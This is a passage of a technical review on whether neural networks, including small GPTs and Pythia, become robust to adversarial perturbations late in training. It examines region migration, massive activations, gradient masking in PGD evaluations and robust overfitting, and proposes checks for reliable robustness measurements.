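In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Zambianco and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on noisy binary inputs and tested them on clean ones. The transformers succeeded on selected sparse parity and majority functions (a majority function's label depends on whether most of the relevant bits are 1). LSTMs, an older type of sequence model, failed on these functions even with modest noise. Transformers typically failed on random functions of a few bits.

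The effect of input noise depends on the type of function being learned. Suppose the label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with 25% probability. If all three bits are 1 in the noisy input, the chance that they were all originally 1 is 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction is therefore 0 for every input, and a network that minimises its errors on the noisy data will not learn the true rule. For parity, in contrast, the parity of the noisy bits is still the best prediction.

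Peters and colleagues found the same problem more generally. The best solution for noisy inputs was often less sensitive than the true function, meaning that changing a single bit altered its output less often. Transformers already tend towards simple functions, which makes it harder for them to leave this solution. Longer training on the same noisy data probably would not help when the wrong rule fits that data best.

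Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks on images with most pixels randomised, and the networks still classified clean images well. They found that such networks choose the class whose average training image is closest to the input. Averaging cancels independent noise, so a large training set can reveal the signal even when each image is barely recognisable. This resembles the linear classifier with many examples per noise dimension. The result shows that networks can learn from noisy inputs without a late phase that removes noise.

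### When networks drop noise inputs

Much of the difference between these results comes from the amount of data and whether the experiment used weight decay. The table compares the clearest cases, including Beck and colleagues' linear classifier.

| Noise inputs per training example | Weight penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (Pearce and colleagues, 27 bits and 1,200 sequences) | L1 | noise weights fall to nearly zero as the network generalises |
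| below 0.5 (Beck and colleagues, linear) | none | the noise share falls towards zero in proportion to 1/log t |
| 100 (Walker and colleagues, XOR) | L2 | robustness to random noise improves after generalisation |
| 200 (Xu and colleagues, XOR with flipped labels) | none | the network keeps memorised noise for as long as the theorem applies |

Counting inputs can be misleading for neural networks. Pearce and colleagues' networks kept memorising when weight decay was too weak, even though, by the linear threshold, 1,200 sequences are far too many to memorise with 27 distractors and the noise should disappear without any weight decay. A network can respond to combinations of inputs, and 27 distractors form 351 pairs and 2,925 triples, so the network has more noise features available than training examples. A useful version of the threshold would have to count the features that the network can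 compute.

The rule's simplicity also matters. A few neurons can compute the parity of three bits, with weights that need not grow with the training set, whereas memorising requires larger weights as examples are added. In the XOR task, the total weight needed to fit the labels from noise alone grows with the square root of the number of examples, and at 400 examples it about equals the weight needed to fit them from the signal alone. Weight decay therefore favours the signal more strongly as the dataset grows. Even then, the solution with the least total weight in that task uses both signal and noise, because using a little of each example's noise adds very little weight. In the parity task, a distractor bit shared by many sequences helps fit some and makes others harder to fit, so weight decay can remove its weight with almost no effect on the overall fit.

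Flipped labels would change this balance, because weight decay could not remove the noise used to fit them unless the network stopped fitting some of those labels. Walker and colleagues' XOR data and Pearce and colleagues' parity data had only correct labels. Leon included flipped labels in XOR runs but did not test robustness. A direct test would be to train the same XOR network with and without flipped labels, at several strengths of weight decay, and record both accuracy on the flipped examples and the worst-case noise shift. If robustness improved only when the network stopped fitting the flipped labels, the late gain would come from forgetting memorised noise. An improvement while the network still fitted them would more likely come from the loss of starting weights or a more localised form of memorisation.

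## Image classifiers and language models trained far past generalisation

Some researchers have trained image and text networks for hundreds of thousands of steps and tracked how well the networks withstand attacks. Their results are the main evidence that ordinary networks become robust late in training.

### The first report

After each training step, Humayun and colleagues generated new adversarial versions of the test images and plotted accuracy on them alongside accuracy on the clean images. Their PGD attack could change each pixel by up to ε, and they tested six values of ε from 0.03 to 0.20. The attack took 10 steps of size 0.0156, or 100 steps of that size for handwritten digits. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), these limits range from about 8 to 51 brightness levels on the usual 0–255 scale.

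Their best-known result comes from a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network in which shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to its output. They trained it on CIFAR-10 from ordinary starting weights. Clean accuracy levelled off first. Accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched clean accuracy by 200,000 steps.

A much smaller network, with four layers of 200 neurons, was trained on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps, or 20,000 passes through the data. It also began to withstand attacks after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes.

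The team found late gains in robustness in three more image networks: convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a wider ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten easily recognised classes. They also trained a 12-layer GPT, a small language model, to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. For this model, the attack altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent characters inside the model. Robustness to changes of 0.03 rose late.

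Another MNIST network had its starting weights multiplied by eight, a known way to delay generalisation. Its robustness then rose and fell repeatedly, so a single late measurement could have been taken at a peak or a trough.

All these networks were trained with Adam and without batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each neuron's input. Only the MNIST networks used weight decay, at 0.01. The results depend on PGD being an effective attack on such networks, which other researchers have reason to doubt.

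### Counting the switching boundaries

To explain the late gain, Humayun and colleagues looked at where neurons switch on and off. Each ReLU neuron has a boundary in the input space where it switches. These boundaries divide the space into regions, and within each region the whole network is linear. Local complexity measures how many boundaries pass close to a given input. The calculation has five steps:

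1. Choose an image and 25 random directions at right angles to one another.
2. Move a distance of 0.005 from the image, both ways along each direction, to get 50 points around it.
3. Feed the 50 points into the first layer and count the neurons that are on for some points and off for others.
4. Pass the layer's 50 outputs to the next layer, count again, and continue through the network.
5. Add up the counts for all the layers, then average the totals over many images.

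The calculation uses neither labels nor the training loss. It is approximate because each layer distorts the shape that the 50 points form. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the distortion stayed small when the points were within about 0.014 of the image. On an MNIST network, the counts followed the same trend over training as exact counts from SplineCam, a program that computes the regions directly.

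A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so an attack that changes each by 0.03 moves the image a distance of 1.7, more than 300 times the radius of the neighbourhood that local complexity covers. A low count therefore does not prove that the network is linear everywhere the attack can reach, although Humayun and colleagues saw similar curves with larger neighbourhoods.

### A fall, a rise and a second fall

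Over a training run, local complexity usually goes through three phases.

Local complexity first falls from its starting value. This phase depends on the starting weights and disappears when they are very large. Local complexity then rises, generally until the network fits the training set. In the MNIST networks, it rose more sharply around training images than around test images, as one might expect if neurons were bending the network's output to fit individual examples. In the CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, the training and test curves were almost identical.

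During the second fall in local complexity, boundaries move away from both training and test images. In the MNIST networks, local complexity also fell around random points. To locate the boundaries, Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to draw every region in flat slices of the input space that passed through three training images. The boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They named this process region migration.

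Humayun and colleagues compared squares of equal area late in training in the MNIST network with enlarged starting weights. Two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two further away contained 33,273 and 32,018. They add on their project page that deeper layers migrate more than shallow ones, because neurons in deeper layers can respond to smaller parts of the input space.

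In every run, the second fall began before the late gain in robustness or generalisation. In the GPT, it began before clean accuracy peaked and continued while robustness rose. This order is consistent with region migration causing robustness, but a third process could cause both.

### Why distant boundaries could help

The example with 10,000 training inputs, each along its own axis, shows how moving boundaries can make a network robust. In the fragile network, 9,999 boundaries pass through each training input. The robust network withstands much larger input shifts. Its negative biases move every boundary at least 50 units away from every training input, so local complexity there is zero.

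The robust network still has one neuron per training example, so it memorises as much as the fragile one. Decision boundaries can move away from the data while the network keeps all its noise features.

Low local complexity does not guarantee robustness either. A linear classifier has no switching boundaries, so its local complexity is always zero, yet the one with 400 noise inputs fails when each of them shifts by 0.15. Because linear classifiers lack these boundaries, region migration cannot explain the late gain that Das and colleagues reported in them.

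In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) defined local complexity slightly differently, as the density of boundaries averaged over small random changes to the biases. They proved that the average length of the score's gradient is at most roughly the local complexity multiplied by the largest factor by which the later layers can amplify a change. Few boundaries near the data therefore imply a small gradient only if the later layers do not amplify changes much.

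Patel and Montúfar also repeated the MNIST experiment with a similar network and 1,000 images. Late in training, local complexity fell and robustness rose. When they doubled the usual starting weights, the gradient shrank at the same time. With the usual starting weights, the gradient sometimes grew late in training, which they traced to stronger amplification in the later layers. A network can still become more robust in that case if its scores grow faster than its gradient, but not because its function has become flatter. They found some evidence of the same late changes on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using fully connected networks that classify such images poorly.

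### What speeds migration up or slows it down

Humayun and colleagues varied the network, the data and the training procedure, and summarised the effects on late robustness in a table.

| Change | Network and data | Late robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Depth from 6 to 12 layers | GPT, Shakespeare | earlier |
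| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Batch normalisation added | ResNet18 and convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | absent or much later |

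"Earlier" here means after fewer training steps. A batch of 512 contains eight times as many images as a batch of 64, so the larger batch saves computation only if the network becomes robust in less than an eighth of the steps. Some of the MNIST rows use the timing of region migration as a proxy for robustness.

The two data rows are consistent with the idea that networks become robust by relying less on memorised noise. Adding correctly labelled images makes the signal more useful relative to the noise of any one example, as in the linear model, while adding randomly labelled images gives the network more to memorise. But the random-label runs also count against this idea, because they show that region migration does not require a network to stop using noise. A network can fit random labels only with noise features, and the networks in those runs still went through migration, but later.

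The evidence on weight decay is inconsistent. The table lists it as delaying late robustness, but according to the text, it can delay or hasten region migration depending on its strength. According to the appendix, more weight decay delays or removes the second fall in local complexity. Patel and Montúfar found the opposite in a two-layer network on MNIST, where the late drop came earlier with stronger weight decay. They also proved that small weights limit local complexity, which is a reason to expect lower values but doesn't predict when the drop happens.

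This disagreement matters because weight decay removes distractor weights in the parity networks. If it also caused late robustness in image networks, increasing it should make the gain appear earlier. Most of the image runs used no weight decay, so the gains in those runs must have another cause.

Batch normalisation has the clearest effect. For each neuron, it subtracts the average of the neuron's weighted sum over the current batch, then rescales the result. The subtraction makes the neuron's boundary pass through the average of the batch's points, where the average squared distance between the points and the boundary is smallest. This holds boundaries close to the data, although a trainable offset can move them afterwards.

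In the convolutional network with batch normalisation, local complexity was higher, boundaries moved away less, and the late gain under attack disappeared. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, local complexity rose throughout training. Since batch normalisation is a standard part of convolutional image networks, the late gain may not occur in many of the networks people use.

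None of this explains the delay. Humayun and colleagues expected boundaries to end up near the decision boundary because a classifier's output has to change most sharply there. They wrote that it is unclear why the migration happens so late and that they have no theoretical justification for the fall, rise and second fall in local complexity. Patel and Montúfar likewise left the training dynamics of local complexity as an open problem.

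### Long runs without a late gain

A later experiment, by a team that includes all three researchers from the original study, had a different outcome. In *GrokAlign*, Walker and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps, or 9,000 passes through the data, with weight decay of 0.001. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell as training continued, even though the attack could change each pixel by only 4/255, about half the smallest change in the original study. When they penalised the network's sensitivity to its inputs instead, robustness improved.

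Several differences could explain the decline. This network had few training images, a squared-error loss and no biases. Without biases, the boundaries of first-layer neurons all pass through the origin, so they cannot move away from the data as freely. The attack was also stronger than PGD alone. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

Robustness to ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur can also decline. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* tested this with a ResNet-50 trained for 90 passes over ImageNet. Freezing the shallow layers early in training, while the deeper layers kept learning, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Continued training of the shallow layers had therefore reduced the network's robustness. This does not directly contradict Humayun and colleagues, because they found most migration in deep layers,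 and a standard ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation. Still, a late gain in robustness to attacks should not be taken to mean a late gain in robustness to random noise.

### A few very large activations

Fahradyan and colleagues proposed a cause for region migration. Earlier research had found that, in large language models, a few activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Setting these massive activations to zero badly damages a model, but fixing them at their average values does almost no harm, so they appear to work like constant biases.

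Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations outside language models. They trained a fully connected network with shortcuts on MNIST, a ResNet18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a larger vision transformer on Imagenette, and a GPT on Shakespeare. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In each case, massive activations appeared as local complexity fell and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. The transformers kept layer normalisation, which rescales each example separately and, unlike batch normalisation, did not prevent the late gain in robustness.

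The attacks were much smaller than those in the original study. The limit was 0.03 for MNIST but 0.0025 for the other image networks, one twelfth of the smallest change that Humayun and colleagues allowed. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.0025 is less than one brightness level out of 255. For the GPT, the limit was 0.01 for each number in an embedding. These results support a late gain in robustness to tiny changes but provide little evidence about larger ones.

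The theory behind the proposal concerns the distance between a layer's input and the switching boundaries of its neurons. Fahradyan and colleagues considered the case where one activation in the input is much larger than all the others combined, and every neuron in the layer gives it enough weight that the others cannot cancel its effect. They proved that if this activation is large enough, the input is further from every boundary than any chosen distance.

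For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.6 on the large activation, other weights with a combined length of 0.8, and a bias of at most 0.1 in size. Suppose also that the other activations have a combined length of at most half the large one. Each unit of the large activation changes the neuron's weighted sum by 0.6, and the other activations can cancel at most 0.4, leaving at least 0.2. The bias can cancel at most another 0.1 in total, so a large activation above 5.5 keeps the input more than 1 unit from the neuron's boundary.

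The condition on the weights is demanding because it has to hold for every neuron. In a layer of 200 neurons with random weights, the large activation would typically have to be more than 2,000 times the combined length of the others to meet the condition for the neuron least sensitive to it. Training could produce weights that meet the condition more easily, but the proposition does not show that it does.

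A second theorem extends the result to a whole network with shortcuts, which carry the large activation from layer to layer. The size this activation needs can grow exponentially with depth, because each layer may amplify a small change to the input. The theorem covers fully connected layers but not attention or normalisation, so it does not strictly apply to the transformers. Layer normalisation may also explain the transformers' robustness. It divides all the activations by their spread, so one huge activation makes the rest smaller, including any change an attacker has introduced. This could protect the network even if no boundary moved.

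### Setting the large activations to zero

Fahradyan and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause region migration by setting the largest ones to zero in trained networks and comparing the effect with that of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured consistency, the percentage of predictions that stay the same under attack, including predictions that were already wrong.

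| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT, Shakespeare | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
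| Pythia 160M, The Pile | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

Removing the largest activations raised local complexity and made predictions much easier to change in all three networks. This is better evidence than a correlation over training, because the researchers intervened on the proposed cause.

However, the intervention also damaged the networks. The GPT's clean accuracy fell from 63% to 26%, and a damaged network may make many of its predictions by narrow margins, so they are easy to flip. Random activations are a weak comparison because removing them changes almost nothing. A fairer comparison would remove other activations until clean accuracy fell by the same amount. Researchers could also replace the massive activations with their average values, which preserves a language model's performance,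 and test whether the model stays robust.

On MNIST, the large activations appeared in the same positions for images of the same class and in different positions for different classes. They therefore carry information about the label, so removing them removes signal. The network may have become robust by representing the class with a few very large numbers, which small changes to the input barely affect. In that case, the robustness would come from better use of signal and would not require the network to forget any noise.

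### Pythia

Fahradyan and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The models learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from The Pile, a large text collection. In the version with 1.4 billion parameters, massive activations grew as local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. Models of other sizes showed the same trend.

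The attack could change each number in an embedding by at most 0.001. No edit to the text produces such a change, because replacing a word swaps its embedding for that of another word. A model that is robust to these changes may therefore still fail on misleading or reworded prompts.

The trend may be real, but robustness was also very low in absolute terms, at least in the 160-million-parameter model. With its massive activations intact, only 6.64% of its predictions survived the attack, so its accuracy under attack was at most that. The percentages in the table are consistent with a test of 512 predictions, of which 34 would have survived with the activations intact and 5 without them.

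The delay was shorter than in the smaller networks, with region migration coming relatively early in Pythia's training instead of long after accuracy had levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the size of the dataset is responsible, since more training data also made robustness appear earlier in the MNIST experiments, but they did not test this by training Pythia on less text. Because migration came early, the Pythia results are better evidence that robustness increases with training than that it arrives after generalisation.

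### Which pixels are noise?

Every attack in these studies could change all the input numbers at once, so a late gain in robustness could have any of three causes. The network might rely less on memorised noise, its scores might grow larger than the effect of leftover starting weights, or it might combine its signal features in a way that is harder to disrupt. The accuracy curves would look similar in all three cases.

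Local complexity does not show whether a network still memorises its training examples, because it counts boundaries without regard to which inputs move a point across them. Results from Humayun and colleagues' fully connected MNIST networks suggest that memorisation can persist. Local complexity still differed clearly between training and test images during the second fall, which they interpreted as a sign that an outsider could work out which images had been in the training set. A network that no longer memorised the noise of individual examples should have similar local complexity for both kinds of image.

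Researchers cannot directly separate the sources in photographs, because nobody knows which pixels are noise. Handwritten digits make this easier. Some MNIST pixels are black in every training image, so an attack confined to them would measure only the effect of leftover weights. To measure memorised noise, researchers could attach a block of random pixels to each digit, train the same network for 100,000 steps, and let the attack change only that block. If accuracy under this attack rose after 10,000 steps, as it did when the attack could change the whole image, they could then compare a run in which each training image keeps the same random pixels with one in which the pixels are redrawn at every step. Only the fixed pixels can identify a training example, so a difference between the two runs would show how much of the late gain comes from forgetting memorised noise.

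## Whether the measured late robustness is real

When PGD fails to fool a network, either no harmful change exists within the limit or the search missed one. The search can miss harmful changes because the network's gradients do not lead to them, a problem called gradient masking. This is a danger in long training runs, because the scores usually keep growing and large scores can disable the search. Gradient masking would then worsen during training, which could by itself produce a curve that looks like delayed robustness.

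### How rounding hides the gradient

The cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes, is −log p, where p is the probability that the softmax function gives the correct class. As Croce and Hein write it, the gradient of this loss with respect to the input is

−(1 − p)·∇z + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ.

Here z is the score of the correct class, zᵢ and pᵢ are the score and probability of wrong class i, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless it has rounded to zero.

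Suppose one wrong class scores g below the correct class and all the others score much lower. Then 1 − p is about e^(−g). Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the next number after 1 is 1 + 2^(−23). Adding less than half of that step, or about 0.00000006, leaves 1 unchanged. At a gap of 15, rounding changes 1 − p by about 17%. Beyond a gap of about 17, p rounds to exactly 1 and the first term of the gradient vanishes.

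The second term lasts longer because the computer stores the small probabilities of the wrong classes as separate numbers, which reach zero only at a gap of roughly 90 to 100, depending on the hardware. While only the second term remains, the attack uses the pixels' effect on the wrong scores and ignores their effect on the correct one, so it can change the input in the wrong direction. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the correct score by 3 and the wrong score by 1, the attack should darken the pixel. Instead it brightens the pixel, which widens the gap between the two scores.

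Multiplying every score by 10 turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 20 without changing any decisions, so it makes the network harder to attack with PGD but no more robust. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack much more effective. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) also found that rescaling the scores by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 clearly changed accuracy under PGD.

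Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, measured the error on the same defence. Its accuracy was 79% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 40% under both AutoAttack and PGD with a loss based on the difference between two scores.

Such a large error was unusual. For 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, accuracy under cross-entropy PGD was only 1 to 3.5 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack. But these networks all came from research on defences, so the comparison is weak evidence about an ordinary network after 200,000 training steps.

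### Why longer training enlarges the scores

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can easily reduce the loss further by enlarging all the scores. In a network without biases, larger weights are enough to do this. With four layers, increasing every weight by 20% multiplies the scores by 1.2⁴, or about 2.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113 without weight decay. After the networks had fitted the training set, the weight updates aligned closely with the direction that only rescales the scores, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.

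The same rounding then interfered with training. In some runs, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when p rounded to 1 for a large share of the training examples. This happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. The networks then generalised without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially.

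A long run in 32-bit arithmetic can therefore be misleading, because training may stop improving the network just as the robustness measured with PGD starts to rise.

How soon this happens depends on the optimiser and the loss. Under plain gradient descent on a linear classifier, the gap grows as log t, so each extra unit multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7. Adam divides its updates by the typical size of recent gradients, so the scores can keep growing quickly even when the loss is tiny. Squared-error loss avoids the problem because it pulls the scores towards fixed targets. If the targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gap stays near 1, far too small for rounding to matter.

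### Defences that only blocked the search

Defensive distillation, one of the best-known failed defences, relied on large scores. Carlini and Wagner examined it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The method trains two networks of the same size. The first divides its scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities at the same temperature, and then runs at a temperature of 1.

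*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains that the second network compensates for the division by learning scores that are larger in proportion to the temperature. At a temperature of 30, a network that needs a gap of 3 between scores after the division learns a gap of 90 before it, which is large enough for the whole gradient to round to zero. The defence initially defeated every known attack. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Carlini and Wagner got around it by dividing the scores by the temperature before computing the gradients.

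Other defences blocked the gradient in other ways. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on steps with no usable gradient, on randomness, or on computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on blocking the gradient.

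Masking can also be unintentional. GAIR-AT, a variant of adversarial training, withstood several versions of PGD but did much worse against the other three attacks in AutoAttack, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022).

AutoAttack addresses the scale problem with a loss that divides one difference between scores by another:

−(z − highest wrong score)/(highest score − third-highest score).

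Scores of 40, 10 and 0 give −0.75, and so do scores of 4, 1 and 0. The formula needs at least three classes. If a two-class network outputs a single score, the attack can push that score towards the opposite sign. Yu and colleagues instead rescale the scores at every attack step to keep rounding errors small. With 100 steps, their attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on the defence whose robustness ordinary PGD had overestimated.

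AutoAttack can miss harmful changes too. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) lists two defences against which gradient-free attacks were stronger than AutoAttack's gradient-based ones. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes extreme gradient masking in a fully differentiable network with a skip connection, a shortcut that many image networks contain.

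### Which late gains survive

Humayun and colleagues' PGD results on photographs are the most doubtful. They trained these networks with Adam and no weight decay, which lets the scores grow freely. They mention no restarts. Their attack takes ten steps of 0.0156, so it can move a pixel by at most 0.156. If it starts from the original image, it cannot reach the limits of 0.16 and 0.20.

It is also surprising that ordinary training left the ResNet18 almost as accurate under attack as on clean images, since even the smallest limit was 0.03, or about 8/255. All 15 of the CIFAR-10 networks in Yu and colleagues' comparison were built to withstand such changes, but each lost at least 23 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The result would be less surprising if Humayun and colleagues had standardised the pixel values, since a limit of 0.03 would then correspond to only about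 2/255.

An appendix figure in the same paper shows that accuracy under AutoAttack also rises, which is evidence that the late gain is partly real. However, the caption does not give the perturbation limit or the number of steps, so the figure cannot confirm the size of the gains under PGD. Fahradyan and colleagues overlook this figure when they describe the original study as using only PGD.

Fahradyan and colleagues report running AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks for 10 steps with five restarts, compared with 100 steps in the standard version, and allowing the gradient-free Square Attack 2,000 queries instead of 5,000. This test is weaker than standard AutoAttack, but it includes the loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Growing scores alone are therefore unlikely to explain the late gains they found on images. For photographs, however, those gains apply only to tiny changes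 to the input.

The tests on the GPT and Pythia models did not include Square Attack, so every attack relied on gradients. Score growth is again unlikely to explain the measured robustness, but other kinds of masking still could.

The MNIST results are more reliable. Fahradyan and colleagues trained their MNIST networks with squared-error loss, following the original study's setup, so rounding should not have affected the attacks. The original study also used 100 attack steps on MNIST, enough to reach every limit.

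Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found a similar late gain before grokking had a name. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data and raised the learning rate as the loss fell. They rescaled the loss before computing gradients so that training could continue when the loss was tiny. They compared five saved copies of the network.

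| Passes through the data | Training loss | Margin relative to the weights | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.0012 | 99.1% |

Even in the first copy, a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ implies an average gap of at least 23 on the training images, so PGD with the cross-entropy loss could have failed on all five. Lyu and Li instead used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and uses differences between scores. Changing the attack's settings hardly affected the results.

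On test images, the five copies were almost equally robust to changes of length below about 0.2. For longer changes, robustness improved steadily over the first four copies. The last 9,000 passes more than doubled the margin but made little or no difference to robustness at some lengths. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's sensitivity to its inputs may also have changed during training. The measurements are good evidence for a real late gain, but they come from handwritten digits and do not show whether the network relied less on noise.

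Tests with random noise need no gradient, so gradient masking cannot explain the late gain in robustness that Walker and colleagues measured by adding such noise to the XOR data. In a small test described in the blog post *Robustness and Generalisation*, an MNIST network also withstood stronger random changes after grokking than before. That comparison covers the period in which clean accuracy rose, so it does not show that robustness kept increasing afterwards.

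### Robust overfitting

Research on adversarial training has found the opposite trend. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images, using PGD to generate new perturbations throughout training. Its test accuracy under attack peaked at about 57%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and fell to about 49% by the end, while its accuracy on perturbed training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and found that stopping training at the peak gave about as much robustness as many newer training methods.

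Growing scores cannot easily explain this decline, because masking makes a network look more robust than it is. A successful attack produces an image that the network misclassifies, but an attack can fail even when such images exist. A fall in accuracy under a fixed attack is therefore usually more reliable evidence than a rise.

Both trends can occur because the networks start with different levels of robustness. After ordinary training has reached high clean accuracy, a network may still fail on nearly every attacked image, so it has plenty of room to improve. An adversarially trained network has already learned much of what makes it robust on new images. Further training mainly fits the remaining difficult training images, and it can do this by memorising their noise. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) showed that networks can fit altered images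 even when the labels are random, and linked such memorisation to robust overfitting. Robustness declined similarly in the adversarially trained linear classifiers of Donhauser and colleagues.

The size of the attack also matters, because a network could become more robust to tiny changes in its input while becoming less robust to larger ones. Rice and colleagues used a limit of 8/255, about 12 times the limit at which Fahradyan and colleagues found late gains on photographs.

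Robustness can also decline without adversarial training. The ordinary convolutional network in *GrokAlign* became less robust, and memorisation of its small training set may also have contributed there. Training ordinary networks on different numbers of images, and attacking each saved copy at several limits, would show where the trend changes between improvement and decline.

### What a convincing measurement needs

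Most of these checks need no further training, only saved copies of the network. The third, fifth and sixth adapt warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

1. **Record the score gaps.** For each copy, report the typical gap on test images and the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero. If accuracy under attack rises as the gaps pass 17, rounding is a likely cause.
2. **Remove the effect of scale.** Repeat the attack with a loss based on score differences, or divide the scores by their gap first. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic only moves the threshold from about 17 to about 37.
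3. **Use attacks that need no gradient from the network under test.** Square Attack is one option. Another is to take harmful images found on early copies and try them on later ones. Random sampling should not find harmful changes where the gradient-based attack finds none.
4. **Give the attack enough steps and restarts.** Increase both until accuracy stops falling, especially for the latest copies, and then use the same settings for every copy.
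5. **Raise the limit until the attack must succeed.** If pixels run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give that image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, accuracy above 10% proves that the attack is failing.
6. **Compare one-step and many-step attacks.** If a single large step does more damage than many small ones, the longer search has probably got stuck.
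7. **Calculate a guaranteed safe distance where possible.** Dividing an example's score gap by the fastest rate at which the gap can change gives a distance within which no attack can succeed. If this distance grows late in training, the network has a stronger guarantee that does not depend on any attack.

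## Changes to training that make networks drop noise features

A real late gain in robustness may simply come from weight decay, which slowly shrinks the weights on inputs that never vary in the training data. Weights on noise that varies between examples are harder to remove, because the network uses them to fit its training set.

### Weight decay on unused inputs

Each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay, and then adds the update from the loss. If a pixel is black in every training image, the loss adds nothing to its weights, so they shrink exponentially. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01, they lose a fraction 10⁻⁵ of their size per step, so they halve every ln 2/10⁻⁵ ≈ 69,000 steps.

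Suppose a shift of length 5 in the unused directions flips a prediction early in training. If the scores stay the same while the unused weights shrink, the shift needed to flip it grows to 10 after 69,000 steps and to 37 after 200,000, with no change in clean accuracy. This produces delayed robustness without the network learning anything new about the signal or forgetting anything about its training examples.

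This could account for part of the late gain in Humayun and colleagues' MNIST networks, the only ones they trained with weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay would have shrunk the unused weights to 37% of their starting size over 100,000 steps.

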